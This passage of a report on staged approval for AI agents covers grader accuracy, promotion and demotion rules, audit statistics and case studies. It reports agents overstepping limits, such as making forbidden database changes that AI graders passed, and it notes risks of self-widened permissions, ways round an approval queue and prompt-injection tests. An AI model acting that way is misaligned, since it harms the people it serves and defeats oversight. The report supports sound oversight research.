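Such checks can also pass bad work because they test only what somebody thought to test. They passed the bad code changes that Sun and colleagues planted, for example. Checking the final result can also miss mistakes made along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of simulated airline service in which 8% to 17% of the agent's changes to data broke the airline's policy even when the final database was correct.

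#### When the grader reads a polite conversation

Im's own experiment shows how badly an AI grader can check outcomes. Agents handled 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the exchange ended pleasantly, and the AI grader passed the conversation.

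Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The AI grader passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger model passed 6 without the document. With it, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule had the advantage of the benchmark's answer key, which showed whether a change was called for. A shop has no such key for a new request, though it can write a program for the clear parts of its policy, such as refusing refunds after 30 days.

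The grader also gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring of the final database only 56.2% of the time. Running a grader again therefore does not test its accuracy.

#### Why graders need human labels

A grader's verdicts need the same correction as a human reviewer's decisions, so people have to label a sample to measure how often the grader rejects correct work and how often it rejects wrong work.

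Suppose a grader rejects 8% of 10,000 refunds. In a labelled sample, it rejects 5% of correct refunds and 60% of wrong ones (12 of 20). The formula used for reviewers then gives an estimated true error rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 5.5%.

But with only 20 wrong refunds in the sample, the 60% could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even if every other number is exact, the error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. Grading another 100,000 refunds would not narrow that range, because more automated verdicts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human labels, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that people who use AI graders typically report the raw pass rate without a confidence interval.

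The labelled cases should be a random sample of the work the grader judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* explicitly assumes this for its calibration methods. If the shop labels only the disputes that reached a manager, it will learn only how the grader handles such disputes.

An old sample can also mislead. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied AI graders that stayed the same while developers upgraded the agents. The main data came from coding agents whose work Li could check with tests. The graders passed a larger share of failed attempts as the agents became more capable, perhaps because a better agent's mistakes look more convincing.

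Correcting for the grader's errors on the old agent raised the error in the estimated difference between the old and new agents from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In a separate test with two customer-service agents, one grader rated the worse agent higher, reversing a nine-point gap, because it penalised a habit that did not affect the benchmark score.

Li recommends checking the current work of both versions of the agent on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the AI grader's verdicts made the confidence interval only 5% narrower than using the labels alone. A shop that upgrades its agent should therefore expect to pay people to label a fresh sample of the new agent's refunds, no matter how many of the old agent's refunds the grader has already judged.

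## Rules for granting, monitoring and withdrawing autonomy

An organisation that has tested its reviewers and audited the agent's work still has to decide what the agent may do alone. It helps to write the rule for this decision before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the manager who wants the savings from autonomy also decides when the agent's record looks good enough.

### One action class at a time

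The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one action class at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely replace the credentials that other systems use to log in. If a restart goes wrong, an engineer can usually restart the service again, but a botched credential change can lock engineers out of the systems they would need to repair it.

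Each class therefore needs its own record, which should include proposals that people rejected or never answered. A log of only the actions that ran would omit the agent's worst proposals. Jarmak would also attach later reversals to the original approval. A class should not be promoted if its approval rate is rising while engineers are undoing more of its actions.

One suggested threshold is to promote a class once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak traces that figure to a practitioner's article, which offers no measurements to support it. A class could meet this threshold while reviewers still changed or refused one proposal in 20, which may be fine for internal notes but not for payments. Jarmak would instead start from the smallest rise in failures that would make the permission unacceptable, then work out how many cases are needed to detect it. Some classes will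 never have that many cases, so their own record can't justify autonomy even if it contains no failures.

Deciding how finely to divide the classes is hard. If the shop treats all refunds as one class, thousands of easy cases can hide a bad record on disputes. If it separates refunds by product, country and reason, most classes will have only a handful of cases each. A reasonable compromise is to split a class only where the harm from a mistake or the likely error rate changes sharply.

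### Actions that no clean record should release

The software that Taneja and Weber sell sorts an agent's commands into 33 action classes and always requires human approval for 13 of them. Those 13 include deleting a code repository, running code fetched from the internet, reading credentials, changing who has access to a system, and deploying software. Each class has a severity rank, and any class ranked 75 or above always needs human approval.

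A clean record is evidence of how often an agent fails, but not of how much a failure costs. Suppose the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong. If each mistake costs $40, the average loss is 4 cents per action, which is less than the cost of a review. If the action is deleting a customer database and a mistake costs $500,000, the average loss is $500 per action, which is much more than the cost of a careful review.

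Keeping these classes under approval need not create much work. In one of Taneja and Weber's tests, an agent installed 53 add-on packages and their software stopped it 170 times. Letting the agent read files, edit documentation, run tests and use ordinary shell commands unattended would have removed 145 of those interruptions. The other 25, about one for every two packages, were in classes that the software never releases from approval. The test used one model and one kind of task, so the proportion could be very different with other models or tasks.

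The list is also fairly blunt. When Taneja and Weber checked their classifier by hand, they counted a command that erased a build folder as destructive, although nothing was permanently lost. The classifier reads only the command, so it can't account for backups.

An organisation can sometimes make a dangerous action safer by changing the system so that the action can be undone for a time. The shop could have "delete account" hide the account for 30 days before erasing it, or hold each refund for a day before the money leaves. Hsu and colleagues grade their 12 action classes by reversibility, with a trade that can still be cancelled ranking below a completed payment. The shop might then let the agent hide accounts on its own but still require a person to approve the final erasure. The delay helps only if somebody checks for mistakes before it ends.

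### The Digital Apprentice rule

For classes that are eligible, *The Digital Apprentice* gives one of the more explicit promotion rules. It applies to each of the agent's skills separately. An agent starts by observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. A person can authorise the first move after an observation period. Every later promotion has to meet these conditions:

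- **A falling correction rate.** The software divides the agent's work into consecutive windows with the same number of outputs. The share of outputs that a person corrected must be lower in the current window than it was three windows earlier.
- **A low remaining rate.** The correction rate in the current window must also be at or below a fixed ceiling.
- **A good quality score, where one exists.** If the organisation has a validated way to score outputs, a set share of the window's outputs must reach the minimum score.
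- **Recorded human authorisation.** A person must explicitly approve the promotion. The agent can't promote itself.

Suppose each window has 100 outputs, the ceiling on the correction rate is 3%, and a reviewer corrects 8, 6, 4 and 2 outputs in successive windows. The fourth window passes because its 2% rate is below both the ceiling and the 8% rate three windows earlier. If there is no quality score, the skill is then ready for a person to authorise.

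An agent that never needs a correction can't meet the requirement for a falling correction rate, because its rate is already zero. An agent with a steady 2% rate isn't improving, but in any given window it has about a 40% chance of needing fewer corrections than it did three windows before, so if it keeps trying, it will soon pass by luck. The requirement makes some sense for an agent that is learning one professional's methods, which is the paper's intended setting, but a fixed ceiling on the correction rate, measured over enough cases, would be a better test of whether the agent is good enough.

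#### When the reviewer stops checking

The correction rate falls when a reviewer tires, even if the agent has not improved. If the reviewer starts approving everything, the rate drops to zero and can satisfy both correction-rate conditions for the next three windows.

*The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodic checks with seeded errors and monitoring of the reviewer's engagement. But neither appears in the promotion formula, so an organisation that adopts the formula as written could promote a skill even if its reviewer misses the seeded errors or has disengaged. Adding a minimum catch rate on recent seeded errors to the conditions for promotion would be safer. Someone other than the reviewer should also authorise the promotion, since a reviewer who has stopped checking is unlikely to object.

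*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which describes agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, proposes recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a promotion, and how often they open the evidence behind it. Like review times at an approval gate, these measures are better for detecting neglect than for confirming that a reviewer was careful.

A quality score helps if it doesn't come from the same reviewer. In the paper's pilot, a second language model gave the scores, so the organisation would have to check that model against human judgements too.

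Under the rule, the software automatically demotes a skill if the correction rate rises above a set limit, or if the agent's inputs look too unlike those it has handled before. The skill must then meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a wrong demotion usually adds some reviewing time, while a wrong promotion can harm customers. However, once the agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions and make far fewer corrections. The correction rate can then stay low while the error rate rises, so the shop needs to use audits to measure the rate that triggers demotion.

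The pilot measured quality scores on 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, but did not test the promotion rule. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of producing answers. This is modest evidence that such software can notice and repair a drop in quality, as judged by a language model. Nobody has shown that skills promoted under the rule go on to make few mistakes.

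### Permission with an expiry date

A promotion rule also has to say exactly what it permits. For financial firms, Hsu and colleagues propose a document called an Agent Reliability Profile. It makes a claim about one deployed agent, limited in four ways:

- how much the agent does without a person
- the setting it works in, such as its customers, data and country
- the classes of action that it may and may not take
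- the controls around it, such as spending limits and logs.

One example is a coding agent that may read code, run tests, draft changes and submit them for review. It may work only on certain internal services, and it may not deploy software or read passwords. A person must approve each change before it is merged into the main code. The claim expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

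The refund agent's Profile could record that the agent is reliable when it issues unattended refunds of up to 40 dollars for damaged goods in domestic orders, while the payment service blocks any refund larger than the original payment. The Profile could also prohibit the agent from changing addresses or deleting accounts. It would not justify letting the agent settle a 500-dollar dispute.

The Profile also sets minimum conditions that a good average can't offset. For example, if the agent attempts a prohibited action in testing, the firm may be unable to issue the Profile even if 99% of the agent's refunds are correct. Each Profile states whether its evidence is the firm's description, the firm's tests or tests by an independent assessor. The overall grade is the lowest grade among the four parts, so independent tests of the spending limit can't make up for an untested claim about the setting.

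Hsu and colleagues have yet to show that Profiles predict incidents. The main value of a Profile for staged approval is that it requires an organisation to state what its evidence covers, rather than only that the agent has been approved. A Profile that lists the agent's model version, tools and limits makes it easier to notice when the agent in use is no longer the one people tested.

### When a change reopens the question

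A record describes the combination of model, instructions and tools under which it was collected. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a Profile if a change to the model could alter tested behaviour, if the agent gains access to more systems or a more consequential type of action, or if somebody removes a critical control. In their example of a bank's payment agent, the vendor releases a new model version and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The bank's governance committee can see the suspension the same day.

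A new model that scores better on every benchmark can still make new kinds of mistakes, and reviewers and automated checks may catch only the old kinds. A new tool can cause trouble even if the model is the same. For example, an agent that can read customer records could send them to a stranger once it has an email account, which it could not do during the period the approval record covers.

Not every change needs the same response. For the refund agent, the shop might do the following:

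| Change | Why the old record may not apply | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The error rate and the kinds of mistakes may both change | Repeat the tests on past cases, then run the new version in shadow mode before it acts alone |
| New tool for changing addresses | The agent can combine it with refunds in ways nobody has reviewed | Require approval for any task that uses the tool |
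| Limit raised from 40 to 500 dollars | The record contains no refunds between those amounts | Require approval above 40 dollars and leave smaller refunds unattended |
| Sales begin in another country | The agent has not handled the new rules or language | Require approval for orders from that country |

Which changes need a full retest is still an open question, and Hsu and colleagues list it as one. Retesting also takes time, because ruling out a 2% error rate takes 149 clean cases, as calculated earlier. A class with 100 cases a day could repeat that test in two days, but one with five cases a week would need about 30 weeks. If the vendor changes the model every few months, the slower class will never finish its test. The shop should keep that class under approval unless it can get good evidence from past cases or simulations.

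Some agents also change themselves by saving notes, acquiring skills or rewriting their own procedures. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes setting two limits when a person first grants permission: which changes to the agent the permission can survive, and a ceiling on what the agent can ever do under it. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but can expand only on specified evidence. Evidence the agent produces itself can never raise the ceiling. An agent with a ceiling of 40 dollars on refunds could regain that limit after it was lowered, but couldn't use its own success reports to get a limit of 500.

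Permission can also become unjustified even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If prices begin to swing wildly, the agent is working in conditions the tests didn't cover. The system might then reduce the size of the agent's trades or require approval for each one. A similar change for the shop might be a product recall that brings in ten times the usual number of complaints.

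### Watching the agent after promotion

Once an agent is promoted, a person no longer sees every proposal, so the organisation needs other ways to notice problems. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment crucial for confident adoption of AI. Its AI centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025, reviewed the research and published a report on gaps and unanswered questions. There is no standard method yet, but organisations can combine several methods to offset the weaknesses of each.

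**Random audits** estimate the error rate, including errors nobody has noticed. They are slow because people check only a sample. Some auditing has to continue as long as the agent works unattended.

**Incident reports** from customers and staff can reveal a serious problem within hours, but they are badly skewed. A customer who receives nothing will complain, but one who receives 400 dollars instead of 40 has little reason to. Complaints are therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor way to estimate the error rate.

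**Drift measures** track changes in the work. The shop could watch the average refund, the share of disputes, or how often the agent says it is unsure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing these tests based on the consequences of false alarms and late detection. A change is only a warning, since the average refund may rise because the agent is making mistakes or because the shop has started selling more expensive lamps. *The Digital Apprentice* similarly distinguishes a decline in the agent's performance from a change in the professional's methods or in the scoring, because each calls for a different remedy.

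**Automated checks** examine an action before it takes effect. A fixed rule can block a refund larger than the original payment. A model can look for less obvious problems, but it can also raise many false alarms. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a week and gets 1% of them wrong, a model that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions will produce 16 genuine flags and about 20 false alarms. The people who handle those flags may tire just as approvers do.

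**Rollback** limits the damage from mistakes that earlier checks miss. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's computer network. The software saves a device's settings before an agent changes them and restores them automatically if the device then fails its health checks. This works for mistakes that quickly show up in something the software measures, but health checks would not catch a refund sent to the wrong customer.

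### How long an audit takes to raise the alarm

Suppose the shop's agent takes 2,000 unattended actions a week, and auditors check a random 100 of them and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 1%, they will raise an alarm by chance in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the error rate rises to 3%, perhaps after a model update, the auditors can expect to find three errors a week, which is still below the four that trigger an alarm. The chance that they find four or more in any given week is about 35%, so the alarm takes 2.8 weeks on average. The agent makes 60 faulty actions a week, or about 170 by then, compared with about 57 if the error rate had stayed at 1%. There is about a one in nine chance that five weeks pass without an alarm, during which the agent makes 300 faulty actions.

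A smaller rise in the error rate can do more damage before anyone notices. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance of an alarm each week is 14%, so an alarm takes seven weeks on average. By then the agent has taken about 280 faulty actions.

The shop can detect the rise to 3% sooner if it lowers the threshold or checks more actions.

| Actions audited each week | Errors that raise the alarm | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Weekly chance of an alarm at 3% | Average faulty actions before the alarm |
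|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | One in 54 weeks | 35% | 170 |
| 100 | 3 | One in 13 weeks | 58% | 103 |
| 200 | 6 | One in 62 weeks | 56% | 108 |
| 500 | 11 | One in 76 weeks | 89% | 68 |

Lowering the threshold to three works about as well as doubling the audits, and it may take less staff time. It causes about three more false alarms a year. If each one puts all 2,000 actions back under approval for a week, at 30 seconds per action, the extra reviewing takes about 50 hours a year. An extra 100 audits a week, at five minutes each, take more than 400 hours a year. Doubling the audits would be the better choice if audits were quick or if interrupting the agent were very disruptive.

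The shop could also respond in two steps. After three errors, the auditors would immediately check another 200 actions, and the shop would demote the agent only if that check also went badly. Even 500 audits a week leave an average of 68 faulty actions, because in this example the shop makes only one decision a week and the agent makes 60 mistakes in that time. Checking a smaller batch each day and keeping a running total would shorten the delay.

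These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, an error rate of 3% looks like 1.5%. The weekly chance of an alarm at the original threshold drops from 35% to about 6%, and the agent makes on average more than 900 faulty actions before an alarm. So the shop should test its auditors with seeded errors too.

A single severe mistake, such as a payment to a fraudster's account or a leaked customer file, should stop that class of action immediately, regardless of how many mistakes there were that week.

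### Withdrawing autonomy

Malik's network agents have two automatic demotion rules. If the failure rate for one category of repair passes a threshold within a set period, the agents lose autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to making suggestions that people carry out. Having both rules limits disruption from local faults while still covering faults that affect everything, such as a bad model update. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents alone, with unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases. Other organisations can't copy the rules directly because Malik doesn't give the thresholds.

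Withdrawing autonomy should be easier than granting it. *Making Agents More Consistent* requires a person to authorise each promotion but not a reduction. A failed safety check, a lasting disagreement with shadow runs, or a change in how often the checks fail can return some or all of a routine's work to closer supervision. This is a good default as long as the people who receive the work have time to do it. If a demotion sends 2,000 extra requests a week to a reviewer who already has 500, the reviewer may click through most of them without checking them properly.

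Requiring approval again may not be enough. If the error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, a reviewer would have to catch two thirds of the mistakes to bring the rate among completed actions back to about 1%, and few groups in the experiments did that well. If the shop doesn't know what has gone wrong, it is often safer to have employees do the work until somebody finds the cause.

The demotion also has to apply to actions that have been authorised but not yet carried out. Shajari describes a system that authorises and queues a trade, then reduces the agent's limit before the trade runs. A simple queue would still carry out the trade because it already has permission. In Shajari's design, each permission carries a version number, and the software that places the trade rejects permissions whose number is out of date. The shop would need something similar to stop 30 queued refunds when it demotes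 the agent at noon.

Organisations should test whether they can withdraw an agent's autonomy before they need to in an emergency. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an agent was not allowed to make, and a later audit found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. An organisation can switch off a component on purpose, or withdraw autonomy for a harmless class of actions, and check whether the agent stops.

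### When people should take over and hand back

An alarm that counts errors each week forgets last week's errors. That wastes information if mistakes come in clusters, as they may when an agent builds on its own earlier errors. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, which was developed for events that make further events more likely. In its simplest form,

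current error rate = normal rate + a contribution from each past error, which fades with time

Suppose the agent normally makes 0.1 errors a day, and each error raises the rate by 0.2, an increase that halves every two days. Just after an error, the rate is 0.3 a day. Two days later it is 0.2, and after eight days without another error it is nearly back to normal. A supervisor should therefore watch closely just after an error and can relax as time passes without another.

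Yan and colleagues found some evidence of clustering in real logs. They labelled errors in 163 coding-agent sessions, fitted their model to some of the sessions, and held back 78, containing 52 errors, for testing. On the held-back sessions, a model that used past errors predicted new ones better than a model that ignored them. The same was true of failures in 950 runs of a benchmark. They call both analyses exploratory, and the labels are provisional. Clustering doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because a difficult stretch of work could cause several.

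They then simulated a project in which control could pass between an AI and a person. The person made fewer errors but cost more, and each handover added a cost. A learning program looked for the best times to switch. It tended to give control to the person after errors and return it to the AI after a quiet period. Switching this way scored better than leaving either in charge throughout.

The best amount of human control depended heavily on the simulations' assumptions. When projects began under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors clustered weakly, 46.4% at the standard setting and 73.6% if they clustered strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Organisations can't take a takeover threshold from these simulations, but they should expect the right one to differ between tasks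 where mistakes are isolated and tasks where each mistake spoils later work.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly. In the audit example, auditors check only 5% of actions, so most errors go unseen and the agent can look safe during a cluster of errors. Yan and colleagues note that delays in noticing errors may justify longer supervision. Switches in their model happen after a random delay, so it suits decisions about regular supervision. A critical incident still needs an immediate stop.

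A period without reported errors is fairly weak evidence that a fault has gone, especially if few people were checking. If the shop traces a run of wrong refunds to a faulty note in the agent's memory, it can correct the note, replay the affected cases and restore autonomy quite quickly. If it never finds the cause, the class should qualify again on new cases from the date of the demotion onward. The earlier clean record can't show that the fault has gone, because the agent already had that record when it began to fail.

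## What happened where staged approval was used

Organisations rarely publish what they knew when they stopped requiring human approval for an AI system's actions, or what happened afterwards. Five of the better-documented cases come from coding, scientific computing, medicine and driving. In two of them, people were still approving the important actions as of the latest report.

| Case | Evidence used or required | Who judged it | Human step removed | What followed |
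|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's new default | Tests of human reviewers and of an automated check | The developer | Approving each action | Faster work, by the developer's own figures |
| PegasusAI Studio | Outcomes after failed runs, not yet collected | The developers | None for submitting jobs | Approval continues |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Physicians' review of the first 250 patients | The company's physicians and a state office | None after seven months | High agreement, and an independent review |
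| Chest X-rays (ChestLink) | An audit of past images, then supervised use | The company, hospitals and a European certifier | Reading X-rays that look clearly normal | Few results from unsupervised use |
| Driverless taxis in California | Road tests, simulation and safety plans | The companies and two state agencies | The safety driver | One company expanded and another lost its permits |

### Coding agents

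Until August 2026, Claude Code prompted users by default to approve its actions. Users could switch the prompts off at any time, giving the agent more autonomy without keeping a record or asking anyone else.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

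Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the change in settings. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can reject it at the prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so the same objection is counted as an interruption instead of a rejection. Interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

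The most experienced group were also unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to trust a coding agent from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The best evidence that people trust an agent more as it performs better comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The rise in success makes it less likely that interventions fell only because people had stopped checking. However, these users work for the developer, and the result doesn't show what share of the remaining mistakes they noticed.

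Autonomy doesn't seem to start with the easiest work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Neither explanation involves evidence that the agent is more reliable on complex work.

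#### What users put in their settings

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Many of the rules were much broader than they looked. A user might allow every command that runs Python, perhaps to avoid approving each test run. But a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so the rule permits nearly anything. Anthropic reports that 43% of users had such rules and another 5% allowed all shell commands outright. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, between about a quarter and a half of active users had given the agent almost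 unlimited use of the shell.

A user who had learned which actions were safe would probably allow some classes of action and keep reviewing others case by case, and some users do this. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Users also reject a much larger share of plans than of single commands, which suggests some judgement about what needs attention. But a rule that allows all Python programs doesn't separate safe actions from dangerous ones, and it looks more like a way to stop the prompts.

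So the usage data probably reflect both judgement and habit, but nobody can work out the proportions from settings and clicks. To separate them, someone would have to check whether users who gave the agent more freedom had seen it make fewer mistakes.

#### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in the user's place, became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic justified giving the agent more autonomy mainly by arguing that the approval process worked badly and the classifier did better, rather than by pointing to a good approval record. As evidence of the approval process's failings, it cited the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands.

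Anthropic also commissioned outside tests, including one of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the classifier helped, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks switched off. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average even without the classifier. The repeated attempts were also similar to one another. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent cases, zero successes rules out only success rates above about 4%.

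Moving to auto mode added a check for users who had switched approval prompts off, but removed one for users who had read every prompt carefully. Auto mode also sets aside rules broad enough to permit any program, so if a user had allowed all Python commands, a classifier now checks them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

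The published results after adoption are mostly about speed. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more code changes for review. These users may already have been more productive, and the figure doesn't show how many of the changes were wrong.

### PegasusAI Studio

The developers of PegasusAI Studio, the scientific computing system described at the start, decided they did not yet have the evidence to remove the remaining approvals. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only suggests actions, at "approve" it needs confirmation for higher-risk actions, and at "autopilot" it needs no confirmation. The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

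The developers settled on the current rules while trying the system out. They let the agent edit the user's own project folders without asking, but not write elsewhere, because by changing its own configuration it could change what it is allowed to do. It must ask before submitting any computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

One of their case studies shows why more autonomy is tempting. A reconstruction of the first black-hole images failed twice because three of its four software environments had not built properly. The agent diagnosed the problem from the system's records, rebuilt the environments with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs finished less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had made only two requests. The developers mention this kind of action, repairing and resubmitting a failed run, as a candidate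 for unattended use.

The system's developers did not treat such successes as enough. So far, the main users have been the developers themselves and collaborators who know the underlying software, and the developers chose the case studies. They designed the software to record, after each failed run, whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user ran the work again, and how that run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The developers had no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote their paper.

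This record should be more informative than approval clicks because it includes an outcome. But a run can finish without errors and still give a wrong scientific result. The record also begins with a failure, so it leaves out mistakes in runs that seemed to go well from the start. To justify unattended resubmission, the developers would also need to know how often users corrected the agent's repair before approving it.

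### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah and the company Doctronic agreed in January 2026 to test an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label and answers the system's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

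State and federal laws don't normally allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

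1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

News reports describe the plan differently. Fortune (2026) gives the quota as 250 renewals for each category of medication. The contract's drug list has nine classes, so the total would be 2,250 renewals if those are the categories Fortune meant.

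The second phase is a sensible intermediate step. Physicians still check every case, but only after the system's decision takes effect, so this phase would show what the system does without prior review. However, a patient could take the wrong medicine before a physician reads the file.

#### How much the quota can show

Even if the physicians found no errors in 250 cases, the zero-failure bound would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per drug. The single quota treats all the drugs on the list as one class, although a mistaken renewal could be far more dangerous for the blood thinner apixaban or the heart-rhythm drug flecainide than for vitamin E or melatonin.

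The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Without a number set in advance, officials have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

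The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wasn't involved in the original decision and complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for immediate suspension. The department refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason to think patients were protected during the first phase, but it isn't evidence about whether the later phases would be safe. The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases in particular, because a doctor handling a refill request may discover that the patient's condition has worsened.

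#### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as a laboratory result. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

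The 97% agreement rate is flattering because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% that the first had not questioned, and had questioned one in 20 of them, at least one physician would have questioned nearly 14% of the recommended renewals.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the file could look complete and the renewal safe. The physicians also reviewed decisions the system had already made, so they were endorsing them rather than assessing the cases blind. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians who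 read the same incomplete file would probably agree with each other too.

The state did look at more than the agreement rate. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It later began an independent evaluation, and officials removed one drug from the list.

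The system erred towards caution, which makes its next version harder to judge. Out of 1,000 requests, it sent about 280 to a physician, and physicians thought about 87 of those referrals (31%) were unnecessary. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. A looser setting would approve some of the 87, but probably also some of the other 193, which physicians agreed needed a person. The 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change, on the cases that the more cautious system approved. The state welcomed the overcaution for now, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quoted it as not "rushing" to reduce it.

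Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. So far it has tested the system under approval and shown that officials can hold back a promotion that the contract allows. Nobody yet knows how the system performs without prior review. If the pilot reaches the third phase, the monthly samples may be too small to find problems quickly. If 10 of 1,000 renewals in a month were wrong, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35%.

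### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, took a narrower approach with ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022. The software writes a final report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. At a new hospital, Oxipit plans to start by auditing past images to see how many the software could have handled. The software then works under radiologists' supervision before it reports any images alone.

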